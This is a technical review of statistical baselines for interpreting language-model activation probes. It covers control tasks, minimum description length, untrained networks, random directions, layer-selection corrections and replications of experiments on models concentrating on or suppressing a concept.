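| Method | Trained: part of speech | Trained: control | Random weights: part of speech | Random weights: control |
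|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Trainable prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

On the trained model, the prompt has the lowest selectivity of the three, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the model with random weights, it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe memorises easily or that the activations make words easy to identify.

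Most safety probes are trained on data with one label per prompt and no repeated words to memorise. If researchers give each prompt its own random label, the training labels contain no rule that applies to new prompts, so any probe's held-out accuracy is at chance. A useful control task needs arbitrary labels that repeat across prompts, for example one label for each topic or source.

### Information and description length

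Pimentel and colleagues propose measuring the information that activations R contain about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss in bits is an upper bound on it, apart from sampling error. Better probes give tighter bounds, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and their probe on BERT, another early language model, had an average loss of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech.

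Pimentel and colleagues' own mathematics limits the usefulness of this measure. If different sentences always give different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. The same would be true of a network with random weights that also keeps sentences distinct, so a perfect probe would reveal nothing about what the model had learned. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who prefer simple probes may be interested in how easily the information can be extracted, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

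Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer one. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations x, but only the sender has the labels y. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block, so with K classes the total length in bits is

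L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1, the last block ends at t_S = n, and p_θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

Suppose there are 800 labels with two classes, and the first 100 take 100 bits to encode. The probe trained on them needs 0.5 bits for each of the next 100 labels, the next probe needs 0.3 bits for each of the following 200, and the last probe needs 0.2 bits for each of the remaining 400. The total is 100 + 50 + 60 + 80 = 290 bits. If the probes learned more slowly and needed 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 bits per label, the total would be 410 bits, although the last probe would be just as good. The code length therefore depends on how quickly the probes learn as well as on how well the last one predicts.

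Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell lists the real task first and the control task second.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Code length (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity is negative, but the code for the real tags is still much shorter. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by code length did not. This makes code length the better measure of how easily a probe can learn a label. But it doesn't protect against confounds. If format and concept always occur together in a contrast set, an easily learned format would give a short code.

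### Untrained networks

Another way to test whether a probe's score reflects what the network learned is to run the same procedure on a network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman used this baseline in 2018 and, according to Hewitt and Liang, found that trained and random networks were easier to tell apart when the probes had fewer training examples.

With plenty of data, a probe can score about as well on the random network as on the trained one. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the control-task paper, reports that a nonlinear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy from a random version of ELMo and 97.0% from the trained model's second layer. Selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the trained layer. The probe on the random network could rely more on word identity, so the similar accuracies don't show that training made no difference.

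A random baseline's score depends on which weights the researchers randomise. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced everything above them with random matrices. On a larger set of labelled text, the probe's accuracy was 95.7% on the random network and 97.8% on the trained first layer. Encoding the labels took 294 thousand bits with the random network, 192 thousand with the trained layer and 462 thousand with the word vectors alone. The random layers therefore made the labels easier to learn than they were from the word vectors alone, presumably by mixing in neighbouring words. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, including its word vectors, and accuracy fell below 50%.

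*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such comparisons routine. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for testing many locations. The paper runs a similar test with 300 film-review sentences and a fully randomised BERT. Some components of the activations correlated at p < 0.05 with whether a review was positive, and a probe scored above chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but it would not remove the probe's success if random layers pass on useful information about the words. A probe on a trained network therefore also needs comparing with one on a randomised network.

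The paper also suggests milder alternatives, such as resetting one block of the network, using a partly trained model or applying a random rotation to the activations. A random rotation doesn't test a linear probe trained on the rotated activations. It moves the group means and the best direction together, so a mean-difference probe scores exactly the same, as does logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights. Rotating the activations while keeping an old direction is equivalent to choosing a random direction.

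An untrained network can show that a safety probe relies on surface features. If a probe for evaluation awareness scores just as well on a network with random weights, the wording and layout of the prompts are enough to explain its score. A higher score on the trained network is weaker evidence that the probe detects evaluation awareness, because training also teaches a model to recognise benchmark format.

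### What activations add to a baseline

Comparing a probe's accuracy with a baseline's can hide what the activations contribute. Suppose a simple baseline, such as word identity, determines a binary label for 60 of 100 examples and is at chance on the other 40, so it gets about 80 right. The activations determine the label for those 40 and for 20 of the others, so a probe trained on the activations also gets about 80 right. The accuracies are equal, yet a probe with access to both word identity and the activations would get all 100 right.

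Conditional probing, which Hewitt and three colleagues proposed in 2021, measures this contribution directly. Researchers train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together:

contribution = loss(baseline) − loss(baseline and activations)

Pimentel and colleagues' "gain" measures the same thing if the probes are perfect. They subtract the loss of a probe on the activations from the loss of a probe on word vectors without context. Since the activations identify the word, the true gain can't be negative. The measured gain was 0.16 bits for English, or 4.4% of the uncertainty about the tag, but −0.13 bits for Turkish. They attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning word identity from limited data. Giving the activation probe the word vectors as well would mostly avoid this problem, because it could ignore the activations if they didn't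 help.

The baseline can use any confound the researcher wants to exclude, such as a prompt's format, length or source. As with regression, the method fails if the confound completely determines the label, because no variation in the label is left for the activations to explain.

### Shuffled labels and flipped signs

Shuffling labels tests whether a score could have arisen by chance with the same activations, sample size and type of probe. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of two language models and trained linear probes to detect the alteration. Each probe had 144 training and 48 test examples. The probes' accuracy was 95.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75.0% on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

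Ferrara then shuffled the labels and retrained each probe 200 times. The accuracies averaged about 50%, with standard deviations of 7.3 and 7.5 points. Guessing on 48 examples would give a standard deviation of √(0.25/48), or 7.2 points, so the spread comes almost entirely from the small test set. In both models, 5% of the shuffled probes reached at least 62.5%, which might look good without the baseline. No shuffled probe matched the real probes, so the p-value is 1/201, just under 0.005.

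The study's original criterion required the most extreme shuffled result to stay within 10 points of chance. More shuffles make an extreme result more likely, so a better estimate of the null would make the test harder to pass. The largest deviations were 12.5 and 10.4 points with five shuffles, and 22.9 and 20.8 points with 200. Ferrara acknowledges the mistake and instead compares the real score with the distribution of shuffled scores.

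Splitting paired prompts at random can push a probe's accuracy far below chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, because the probe tended to give a test example the label of its near-copy. Keeping both members of each pair in the same set raised accuracy to 56%.

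For a mean difference built from pairs, researchers can create a null baseline by randomly flipping the signs of the pairs' differences, as in Noël's content-free directions. This keeps every comparison within a pair. Shuffling the labels freely would compare different questions and add their topic differences to the direction.

But a flipped direction is free of the concept only if the pairs are noisy. Write the difference within pair i as w + eᵢ, where w is the common difference and eᵢ is specific to the pair. With random signs sᵢ, the average of n pairs is

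d = s̄w + (1/n) Σ sᵢeᵢ

where s̄ is the average sign, typically about 1/√n in size. If the eᵢ are unrelated to one another, the second term also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The balance between concept and noise is therefore about the same as in a single pair, and so is the typical cosine with w, apart from its sign.

In the contrast set that Noël reanalysed, one question's direction has a cosine of 0.138 with the full direction, so flipping signs removes most of what the pairs share. In Noël's own framings around fixed tasks, the corresponding cosine is 0.9925. Flipping signs there would usually give almost the same direction or its reverse, so a score that ignores the sign would hardly change. A real signal would then appear no better than its sign-flip null, a problem that random directions don't have.

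### Why a random direction can separate two groups

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so one might expect it to score 0.5. It often does much better. Let δ be the difference between the two group means, Σ the covariance within each group, and u a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions. On average, u picks up an equal share of the squared gap:

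E[(δ·u)²] = ‖δ‖²/d

The variance of the readings along u is uᵀΣu. Its average is tr(Σ)/d, where the trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Dividing the squared gap by the variance gives

E[d′²] ≈ ‖δ‖² / tr(Σ)

The number of dimensions cancels because a random direction captures only a small share of both the gap and the noise. The result is approximate, since the average of a ratio isn't exactly the ratio of the averages. It is most accurate when many directions contribute to the variance.

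Suppose there are 4,096 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and the group means differ by 0.25 in each. Then ‖δ‖² = 4,096 × 0.0625 = 256 and tr(Σ) = 4,096, so the expected d′² for a random direction is 1/16. A random direction therefore typically has a d′ of 0.25, which corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(0.25/√2) = 0.57. The direction of the difference in means has a d′ of 16 and separates the groups perfectly. If the means differed by 1 in only one coordinate, a random direction would typically reach an AUROC of only 0.504. Random directions therefore score higher when the groups differ in many ways at once, as multiple-choice questions and chat requests do.

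Noël, who gives this derivation, calculated an average AUROC of 0.570 for real activations and observed 0.599. But the formula did not predict differences between models. The ratio varied by a factor of 8.2, while the observed AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605.

A random direction is as likely to point one way as the other, so its AUROC falls below 0.5 half the time. In the example, about 95% of random directions would score between 0.36 and 0.64. To beat this baseline, a probe has to score above 0.64, not just above the average of 0.5.

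Random directions can produce a wide range of scores, as Yen's experiment shows. Yen changed a year in short biographies and told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to split the biographies into separate claims and correct any errors. The model sometimes restored the true year from memory and sometimes copied the false one. Yen tested whether a probe trained on other conflicts between a text and the model's knowledge could distinguish 108 restored claims from 62 copied ones. At the last layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, but 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. At layer 19, the probe's AUROC of 0.91 was within the range for random directions.

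Small samples explain little of the range of 0.09 to 0.91. If the groups of 108 and 62 had no real difference between them, the range would be about 0.41 to 0.59. By the formula above, the wider range implies that the squared gap between the group means is about as large as the total variance within the groups. Probes that Yen trained directly on the claims scored between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer, so the groups were very easy to separate.

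Heidari and colleagues found the opposite with their evaluation-awareness probes. They tested ten sets of random directions on 100 prompts from a benchmark and 100 real chat requests, and the AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer of all six models. Random directions always average near 0.5 in the long run, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. They also describe the spread as tight, which is more relevant and supports their claim that the trained direction matters, but ten draws are too few to estimate the extremes well.

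Researchers also have to decide how to draw the random directions. The simplest method makes all directions equally likely, but activations usually vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100, another 900 each have a variance of 1, and the group means differ by 10 on the first coordinate. With equally likely directions, the expected d′² is 100/1,000, and a typical AUROC is 0.59. Directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations typically put about ten times as much weight on the first coordinate as on any other. That coordinate then dominates the readings, and a typical AUROC is about 0.74.

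Yen's result depended on how the random directions were drawn. The last layer remained significant after correction for 21 layers when all directions were equally likely, or when Yen drew them using the covariance of the probe's training data. It was not significant when Yen used the covariance of the tested claims, but that null may be too strict. If the covariance is computed from restored and copied claims together, it includes the difference between the two groups, so the random directions will tend to point along the difference the probe is supposed to find.

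### Choosing the best of many layers

A probe's score at its best layer should be compared with a null's score at the null's best layer. The table shows how the null's best score rises with the number of layers if the layers' results are independent. It uses the example in which a random direction has a typical d′ of 0.25, with any direction that scores below 0.5 reversed.

| Layers tried | Median best AUROC | Exceeded 5% of the time |
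|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

An AUROC of 0.66 would be significant for a layer chosen in advance, but the best of 30 independent layers would reach it on average by chance. Real layers are not independent, because each adds to the residual stream of the one before. Noël estimated that the models Chaudhary and colleagues studied had the equivalent of 4 to 44.5 independent layers, so no single correction for choosing the best layer suits every model.

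The safest method is to repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. For each shuffle, researchers apply the same new labels at every layer, rebuild the directions, score them all and keep the highest score. They then test whether the real maximum is high relative to the distribution of these maxima. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. If researchers use random directions instead, they have to build this similarity in. If the directions change too quickly from layer to layer, the null maximum will be too high because it is taken over more independent scores than the real maximum.

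Cross-validation alone doesn't remove the advantage a probe gains when its best layer is chosen using the scores being reported. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) builds mean-difference directions for whether a language model's attempt at a problem is correct. The main experiments score each attempt with a direction built from other problems, so the test problem doesn't influence the direction. But the paper then reports the highest of these scores over all layers, and acknowledges that it uses the same scores to choose the layer. Choosing the layer on separate data would remove the advantage.

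Researchers can correct each layer's p-value to find out which layers pass, not just whether the best one does. Yen used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of 21 p-values by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. This correction requires many null draws. With 100 shuffled probes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, which becomes 0.21 after correction, so no layer could have passed. With 2,000 random directions, the smallest possible corrected value is about 0.01.

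Yen also tested the highest AUROC by shuffling the claims' labels while keeping the probe fixed. The p-value was 0.0005, the lowest possible with 2,000 shuffles. This is strong evidence that the probe's readings differ between restored and copied claims, but many random directions would pass the same test. Only the comparison with random directions bears on whether the probe has found something shared with its training data, and it gave much weaker evidence.

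### Control tasks and random subspaces in Concept Energy

Some work applies these baselines to quantities other than accuracy. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) examines when two small Pythia models acquire 12 properties of language during training. For part of speech, a probe with 16 classes defines a 15-dimensional subspace. The researchers calculated how sensitive the model's prediction loss is to small changes in the activations, and measured the share π of this sensitivity that lies in the subspace.

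A random subspace of k directions out of d captures a share of k/d on average, so they define

engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

With 15 directions out of 1,024, the random share is about 1.5%, and a subspace that captures 6% has an engagement of about 2. Concept Energy is the real probe's engagement minus the engagement of another probe trained on random word labels.

If both probes have the same number of directions, k/d cancels and Concept Energy is log₂(π_real/π_control). The random subspace then affects only the intermediate measure, which leaves the control task as the baseline for Concept Energy. Any weakness of random word labels as a control therefore carries over to Concept Energy.

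The subtraction seems to remove one artefact. When Wang and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on between 1/4 and 1/64 of the data, peak engagement rose to 1.7–3.1 times its original value, while peak Concept Energy stayed at 0.98–1.14 times. In the larger model, Concept Energy was positive in 59% of measurements during the first 32 training steps and in 90% from step 64 onwards. The values were near zero at the start, as one would expect from a network that has hardly learned anything.

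### Classifiers that read only the text

Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier tests whether the probe's score requires activations at all. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural in sentences where nouns with the opposite number from the subject come between the subject and the verb. The probe reached 93% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common answer and 84.7% for a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb. That single word was therefore enough to achieve more than two thirds of the probe's improvement over the majority answer.

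If a probe beats a text classifier, the label is easier to predict from the activations than from the text features the classifier uses. This can't show that the information is absent from the text. In an ordinary run, the text and the model's weights determine the activations, so a good enough text classifier could always match the probe. Even when the text baseline is strong, the probe may be detecting a subtler property of the text that the baseline missed, rather than the concept.

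A probe that scores lower than a text classifier doesn't necessarily rely on the same features. Yen compared the probe with a language model trained to recognise contradictions between two texts. This model distinguished restored from copied claims with an AUROC of 0.998, which is unsurprising because a restored year visibly contradicts the biography. Yen notes that the task is easy, so the result doesn't show that the probe is weak. But a developer who only wanted to catch altered years wouldn't need a probe.

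The probe and the text classifier should also have the same training data. If researchers fit a probe on one contrast set and test it on another, they should fit the text classifier on the first set too. Noël's word-count classifier was trained on other prompts from the test collection, so it shows how confounded that collection is but is not a fair baseline for the probe.

The clearest comparisons use the same text in both groups. Ferrara ran each prompt through the model twice, once with altered activations and once without, and trained the probe on activations averaged over the prompt. A classifier that reads only the prompts could do no better than chance, so the wording can't explain the probe's 95.8% accuracy.

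## Comparing a concept's reading under different instructions

Ferrara could rule out the wording because both groups contained the same text. Researchers can get much of this advantage without altering any activations by having a model write the same sentence under different instructions. They keep the probe fixed and read it only on that sentence's tokens. Any difference in the reading then can't come from the sentence's words but could come from the instructions, so the choice of which instructions to compare matters a lot.

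### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly," and told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums," while writing.

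Lindsey built a vector for each of 50 words, which range from "milk" and "volcanoes" to "peace". The model receives a prompt such as "Tell me about milk", and h(w) is the activation at the last token before its reply. The concept vector is

v(w) = h(w) − average of h(b) over the baseline words b

The baseline list has 100 entries, such as "desks", "honey" and "justice", with "butterflies" listed twice. Subtracting the average activation for their prompts removes what all such prompts have in common. The resulting vector, v(w), is a mean difference with a single prompt in the positive group. The concept reading is the cosine similarity between v(w) and the activation at each token of the sentence. For comparison, Lindsey computed the same cosines for another 100 words that the prompt doesn't mention, such as "islands" and "cotton".

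Because h(w) is taken just before the model starts to talk about the word, the vector may partly represent being about to say the word, as well as the concept.

Every Claude model had a higher average reading with the think prompt than with the don't-think prompt. Lindsey found that the gap typically appears in the second half of the network, shrinks towards the end, and is usually larger in earlier, less capable models. In most models, the reading was above the baseline even with the don't-think prompt. In Opus 4.1, the reading falls back to the baseline by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it stays above the baseline. Someone who looked only at the final layer would therefore miss the instruction's effect on Opus 4.1.

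Lindsey also replaced the instruction with an incentive. In one pair of prompts, he told the model that it would be rewarded or punished if it thought about the word while writing. In other pairs, the consequence was that the user would be happy or sad, or would donate to a charity or to terrorist organisations. The results were very similar to those with direct instructions, although these prompts contained no instruction about what to think about.

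### A prompt that never mentions the concept

The don't-think prompt is an incomplete control because it also contains the concept word. Comparing it with the think prompt shows that the instruction changes the reading, but not how either reading compares with one from a prompt that never mentions the concept.

A July 2026 replication on Gemma 3 27B added a no-mention condition, in which the prompt only asks for the sentence. It ran all 2,500 pairs of Lindsey's 50 concepts and 50 sentences with both the think and don't-think prompts. The no-mention prompt is the same for every concept, so it needed only 50 more runs. With the think prompt, the reading rose above the no-mention reading from about layer 30 of 62 and levelled off after layer 40. With the don't-think prompt, it was barely above the no-mention reading, and the difference was at most a tenth of the rise with the think prompt.

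This seems to contradict Lindsey's finding that most Claude models still represent the concept when told not to think about it. Lindsey compared the word's reading with those of other words, whereas the replication compared it with the same word's reading under a prompt that doesn't mention the word. The disagreement more likely reflects a real difference between the models than this difference in baselines. Later experiments on Claude models ranked words by how strongly an activation would, on average, push the model towards saying them. The concept almost never ranked first without an instruction, but it sometimes did when the prompt told the model to ignore it.

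Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of the 2,500 runs with the think prompt, usually because it worked the concept into the sentence. It failed in only 4 runs with the don't-think prompt. In those four, the sentence itself contained the forbidden word and the model paraphrased it, for example by changing "fresh bread" to "warm material". The replication dropped all 716 pairs from every condition, leaving 1,784. Some such rule is necessary because a sentence that contains the concept word would raise the reading by itself. But the dropped pairs are plausibly those in which the concept was most active, so the exclusion probably makes the effect look smaller than it is.

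Lindsey's recipe for the vectors also worked poorly on Gemma. Its vectors did not separate unrelated text well from text that was about a concept but didn't name it. The replication therefore relied mainly on a second recipe, which puts the concept word after four short openings such as "I've been thinking about", records the activations at the word itself, and subtracts the average for the baseline words. The baseline words follow the same openings, so the phrase "thinking about" cancels out. The second recipe generally gave larger effects, always in the same direction as the first.

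### Six standard deviations or less than one

On Gemma, the effect looks small, because readings with the think prompt were nearly always within one standard deviation of the readings for the baseline words. Yet Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, ran nearly the same task on 25 open models and found a very large effect for Gemma 3 27B, with a d′ of 6.08. The d′ was 16.06 for GLM 4.6V and 0.83 for GPT-OSS 20B. They used 10 concepts, 50 sentences, a prompt without an instruction as the baseline, and Lindsey's method for constructing the vectors.

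Much of this contradiction comes from the choice of standard deviation. Kowalski and colleagues divided the rise in a concept's reading by the amount that concept's baseline reading varies between sentences. The replication's bands show how much readings vary between concepts. Suppose the average cosine over a sentence has a standard deviation of 0.04 between concepts, but only 0.002 between sentences for any one concept. A rise of 0.012 is then 0.3 standard deviations by the replication's measure and 6 by Kowalski and colleagues' measure. Variation between concepts matters for inferring which concept is active from a single reading, while variation between sentences matters for testing whether an instruction changed the reading of a known concept. For this reason, the replication's main result uses paired differences, which subtract the no-mention reading for the same concept and sentence.

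The comparison with Claude has a similar problem. According to Lindsey's methods section, error bars show the standard error of the mean, which for 50 words is about seven times smaller than the standard deviation. If the shaded bands in Lindsey's graphs also show the standard error, the Gemma results would look much like the Claude results when drawn the same way.

Gemma's architecture may also shrink the cosine. Another replication from July 2026 covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. The Gemma results were very noisy until the researchers subtracted the model's average activation, because a few coordinates of Gemma's activations have extremely large values. For example, each activation might be the sum of the same vector m, of length 100, and a varying part of length 10. If the think prompt raises the varying part's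 component along the concept direction from 0 to 3, the cosine rises by only about 0.03, because the denominator is the length of the whole activation. With m subtracted, it rises by 0.3. If the concept direction has a cosine of 0.05 with m, m also adds about 0.05 to every reading of that concept. This offset differs between concepts, which widens the bands.

The researchers estimated m from 50 prompts that don't mention any concept, so subtracting it can't introduce information about the concept they were measuring. The replication on Gemma 3 27B reports no such subtraction. The paired differences it uses remove the constant 0.05 in this example, but the rise is still ten times too small. This may explain the replication's weak effect better than its own suggestion that Claude Opus has longer activation vectors.

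Kowalski and colleagues avoided the problem by using the raw projection, which isn't divided by the activation's length. The choice between the two measures can determine whether a suppressed concept seems to be present. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine was higher under the don't-think prompt than without any instruction, but the activations were shorter, so the projection was close to its baseline. At the most favourable layer, the d′ for suppression was 0.17, meaning the reading was slightly below the baseline. One reason to take the raised cosine seriously is that transformers rescale each activation before the next module processes it, so later layers depend more on its direction than on its length.

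The figure of 6.08 may be somewhat inflated. Kowalski and colleagues kept every copy that was at least 85% similar to the target sentence. By their measure, adding "dusty" to "The antique vase was carefully wrapped in bubble wrap" leaves it about 95% similar, so a copy that contains the concept word could pass. They told the model to write the sentence "exactly", which should make this less common. The replication on 14 models avoided the problem by supplying the sentence as the model's reply, so the text was identical in every condition and no trials had to be dropped.

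### Which tokens carry the signal

Lindsey found that the concept's reading rises sharply on some tokens but saw no obvious pattern in which ones. On Gemma 3 27B, the rise was largest on words that the concept word could plausibly follow, such as "the", "of" and "in". For example, if the concept is "blood" and the sentence is "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". The reading may therefore partly reflect that the concept word is a candidate for the next token.

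Kowalski and colleagues averaged over 20 models and found the largest rise on punctuation and on determiners such as "the". They suggest that the model needs to store little other information at these tokens, which leaves room for the concept. Both this explanation and the next-word explanation could account for the rise on "the". The rise on punctuation seems to fit the storage explanation better, although a remark about the concept could easily follow a comma. Testing the word "a" would distinguish the two explanations more clearly. It carries about as little information as "the", but "oceans" can't follow it, so a rise on "a" as large as on "the" would count against the next-word explanation.

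On Gemma, vectors made with Lindsey's recipe had trouble recognising text about a concept when the text didn't name it. Yet Kowalski and colleagues used the same recipe on the same model and separated the think prompt from the baseline by six standard deviations. Both results would make sense if the vectors respond more to the concept's name, or to the model being about to say it, than to the topic.

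### Mentioning the word without an instruction

A model might respond to whether the concept word appears in a positive or negative phrase rather than to the instruction. To test this, Lindsey paired the request to write the sentence with mention-only prompts, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The closest control replaces "you" with "I" in the incentive prompt, so that the model will be rewarded or punished if "I" think about aquariums. With these controls, the gap between the positive and negative versions was absent or much smaller than with real instructions.

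The replication on 14 open models found the same result. The gap was somewhat smaller with incentives than with instructions, and much smaller with mention-only prompts, so a positive or negative phrase alone does not produce the full effect.

But these results don't show that mentioning a word leaves its reading at the baseline. Suppose the reading is 0 without a mention, 10 with the think prompt, 2 with the don't-think prompt and 8 with both mention-only prompts. The gap between the two mention-only prompts is then zero, even though mentioning the word produces most of the rise seen with the think prompt. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the mention-only prompts with a no-mention prompt. In the later experiments on Claude that ranked words by their likely effect on the output, a bare mention could raise a concept almost as much as an instruction to concentrate on it.

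### Attention or introspection

Lindsey uses "introspective awareness" to mean a model's ability to describe its own internal states accurately and because of those states. The think experiment tests a related ability, whether models can control these states on request, "analogous to how humans exert intentional control" over some of their mental processes. Lindsey cautions that the effect may not require introspective awareness.

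Lindsey also proposes a simpler explanation. Some attention heads (the units that bring in information from other tokens) probably attend to earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately, so they carry some trace of the word "aquariums" to every later position. The instruction could mark the word or the sentence as more or less worth attending to, and the heads would carry over more or less of it accordingly. A model needs such a mechanism anyway to talk about a topic on request. This mechanism would also explain why incentives work about as well as instructions, if the mark depends on whether the prompt makes the topic desirable.

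The researchers who tested 14 models favour this explanation because the effect was present in models with fewer than a billion parameters and showed no clear trend with size. To compare models of different sizes, they divided the gap at each concept's best layer by its standard deviation across sentences. They also searched the same 19 relative depths in every model, so that deeper models didn't get more chances at a high score. Kowalski and colleagues also found no relation with size in models of 4 to 744 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on their overall measure of control.

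The absence of a trend is only moderate evidence against introspection, because introspective control may not increase with model size, and a trend would be easy to miss with few models per family. Lindsey's other experiments provide better evidence. When Lindsey inserted a concept into the activations and asked whether the model noticed anything, the most capable models did best. But the gap between the "think" and "don't think" instructions was usually larger in less capable models. This suggests that the two abilities don't depend on the same mechanism.

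Kowalski and colleagues report two other results that fit the attention explanation. They followed two Olmo models through training and found that most of the increase in the overall score (from 0 to 1) came before any training as an assistant. The score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.38 in the base models, and to only 0.40 and 0.42 after the remaining training. They also asked models to think about a concept only at a particular layer, and none could. Attention-based marking gives a model no obvious way to do this, but the test is harsh because a layer can't affect earlier layers and whatever it adds is passed on to later ones.

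Other results fit either explanation. Most models could raise the reading in steps when told to think about the concept at increasing intensity, from 1 to 4. They could also concentrate it in a requested part of the sentence, most reliably the end. A mark that varies in strength and position could produce both results. None of these studies reports a direct test, which would block attention from the sentence to the concept word and check whether the reading falls. Even with that attention blocked, later tokens of the instruction may still carry the word.

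### Three instruments on the same sentences

The replication on Gemma 3 27B also measured the concept in two other ways, one of which used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions, called latents, chosen from a large set (about 16,000 here). Many latents respond to a recognisable topic. For each concept, the replication selected up to five latents that were much more active on the concept word than on the baseline words. These latents were active with the think prompt and hardly ever with the don't-think prompt. The replication gives no summary figures because the automatic selection wasn't reliable enough and its author had checked only a few of the latents by hand.

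The other instrument turns an activation into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic's plain-language introduction to the method, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the second model is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers can't check a description directly. They can, however, check how well the second model rebuilds the activation from it. A description can pass this test and still contain invented details.

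The replication used this method on every token of each sentence, with 8 concepts and 16 sentences. GPT-4.1 then scored how clearly each description referred to the concept, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Score | Think prompt | Don't-think prompt | No-mention prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 54.4 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Highest in a sentence, on average | 91.4 | 10.3 | 0.2 |

For the concept "blood", for example, a description from the think condition mentions a meditation on blood and mortality, while descriptions of the same token in the other conditions refer to a sentence-completion or grammar exercise. The no-mention score serves as a check, showing that the descriptions don't mention the concept and GPT-4.1 doesn't detect it when it is absent from the prompt. The don't-think score is low but about 30 times the no-mention score, and it comes from isolated tokens.

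The replication concludes that the effect is large and that the cosine is the crudest of the three instruments, but its results don't establish the second claim. Latents and judge scores both have a floor at zero. A latent outputs nothing until the activation passes a threshold, so a moderate shift across that threshold looks like a change from nothing to something. The cosine has no such floor, and its baseline differs between concepts, so the same shift looks small relative to the variation between baselines. The d′ of 6.08 shows that a linear reading can also separate the conditions almost perfectly when each concept is compared with its own baseline. A fair ranking would require computing the same statistic for all three instruments on the same tokens, such as the AUROC between the think and no-mention conditions.

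Agreement between the instruments makes some errors unlikely. For example, a badly built concept vector couldn't have caused the text descriptions' high scores. The cosine and the latents are less independent, because the replication chose both by contrasting the concept word with the baseline words. If that contrast mostly reflects the word rather than its meaning, both instruments have the same flaw.

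All three instruments also read activations from the same prompts, at nearly the same layer (40 or 41), so any problem with the prompts would affect all three. If attention just copies the word "blood" from the instruction to the sentence, the cosine will rise, the latents for blood will become active, and an accurate description will mention blood. The agreement is good evidence that the think prompt puts information about the concept into the activations, but it doesn't show whether that information is more than a copy of the word. A researcher could test this by describing the concept in the instruction without naming it and checking whether the concept's reading still rises.

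### The white bear

A 1987 psychology experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues suggested that trying not to think about a white bear can make the thought more persistent. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) examine whether telling a language model not to mention something has a similar effect.

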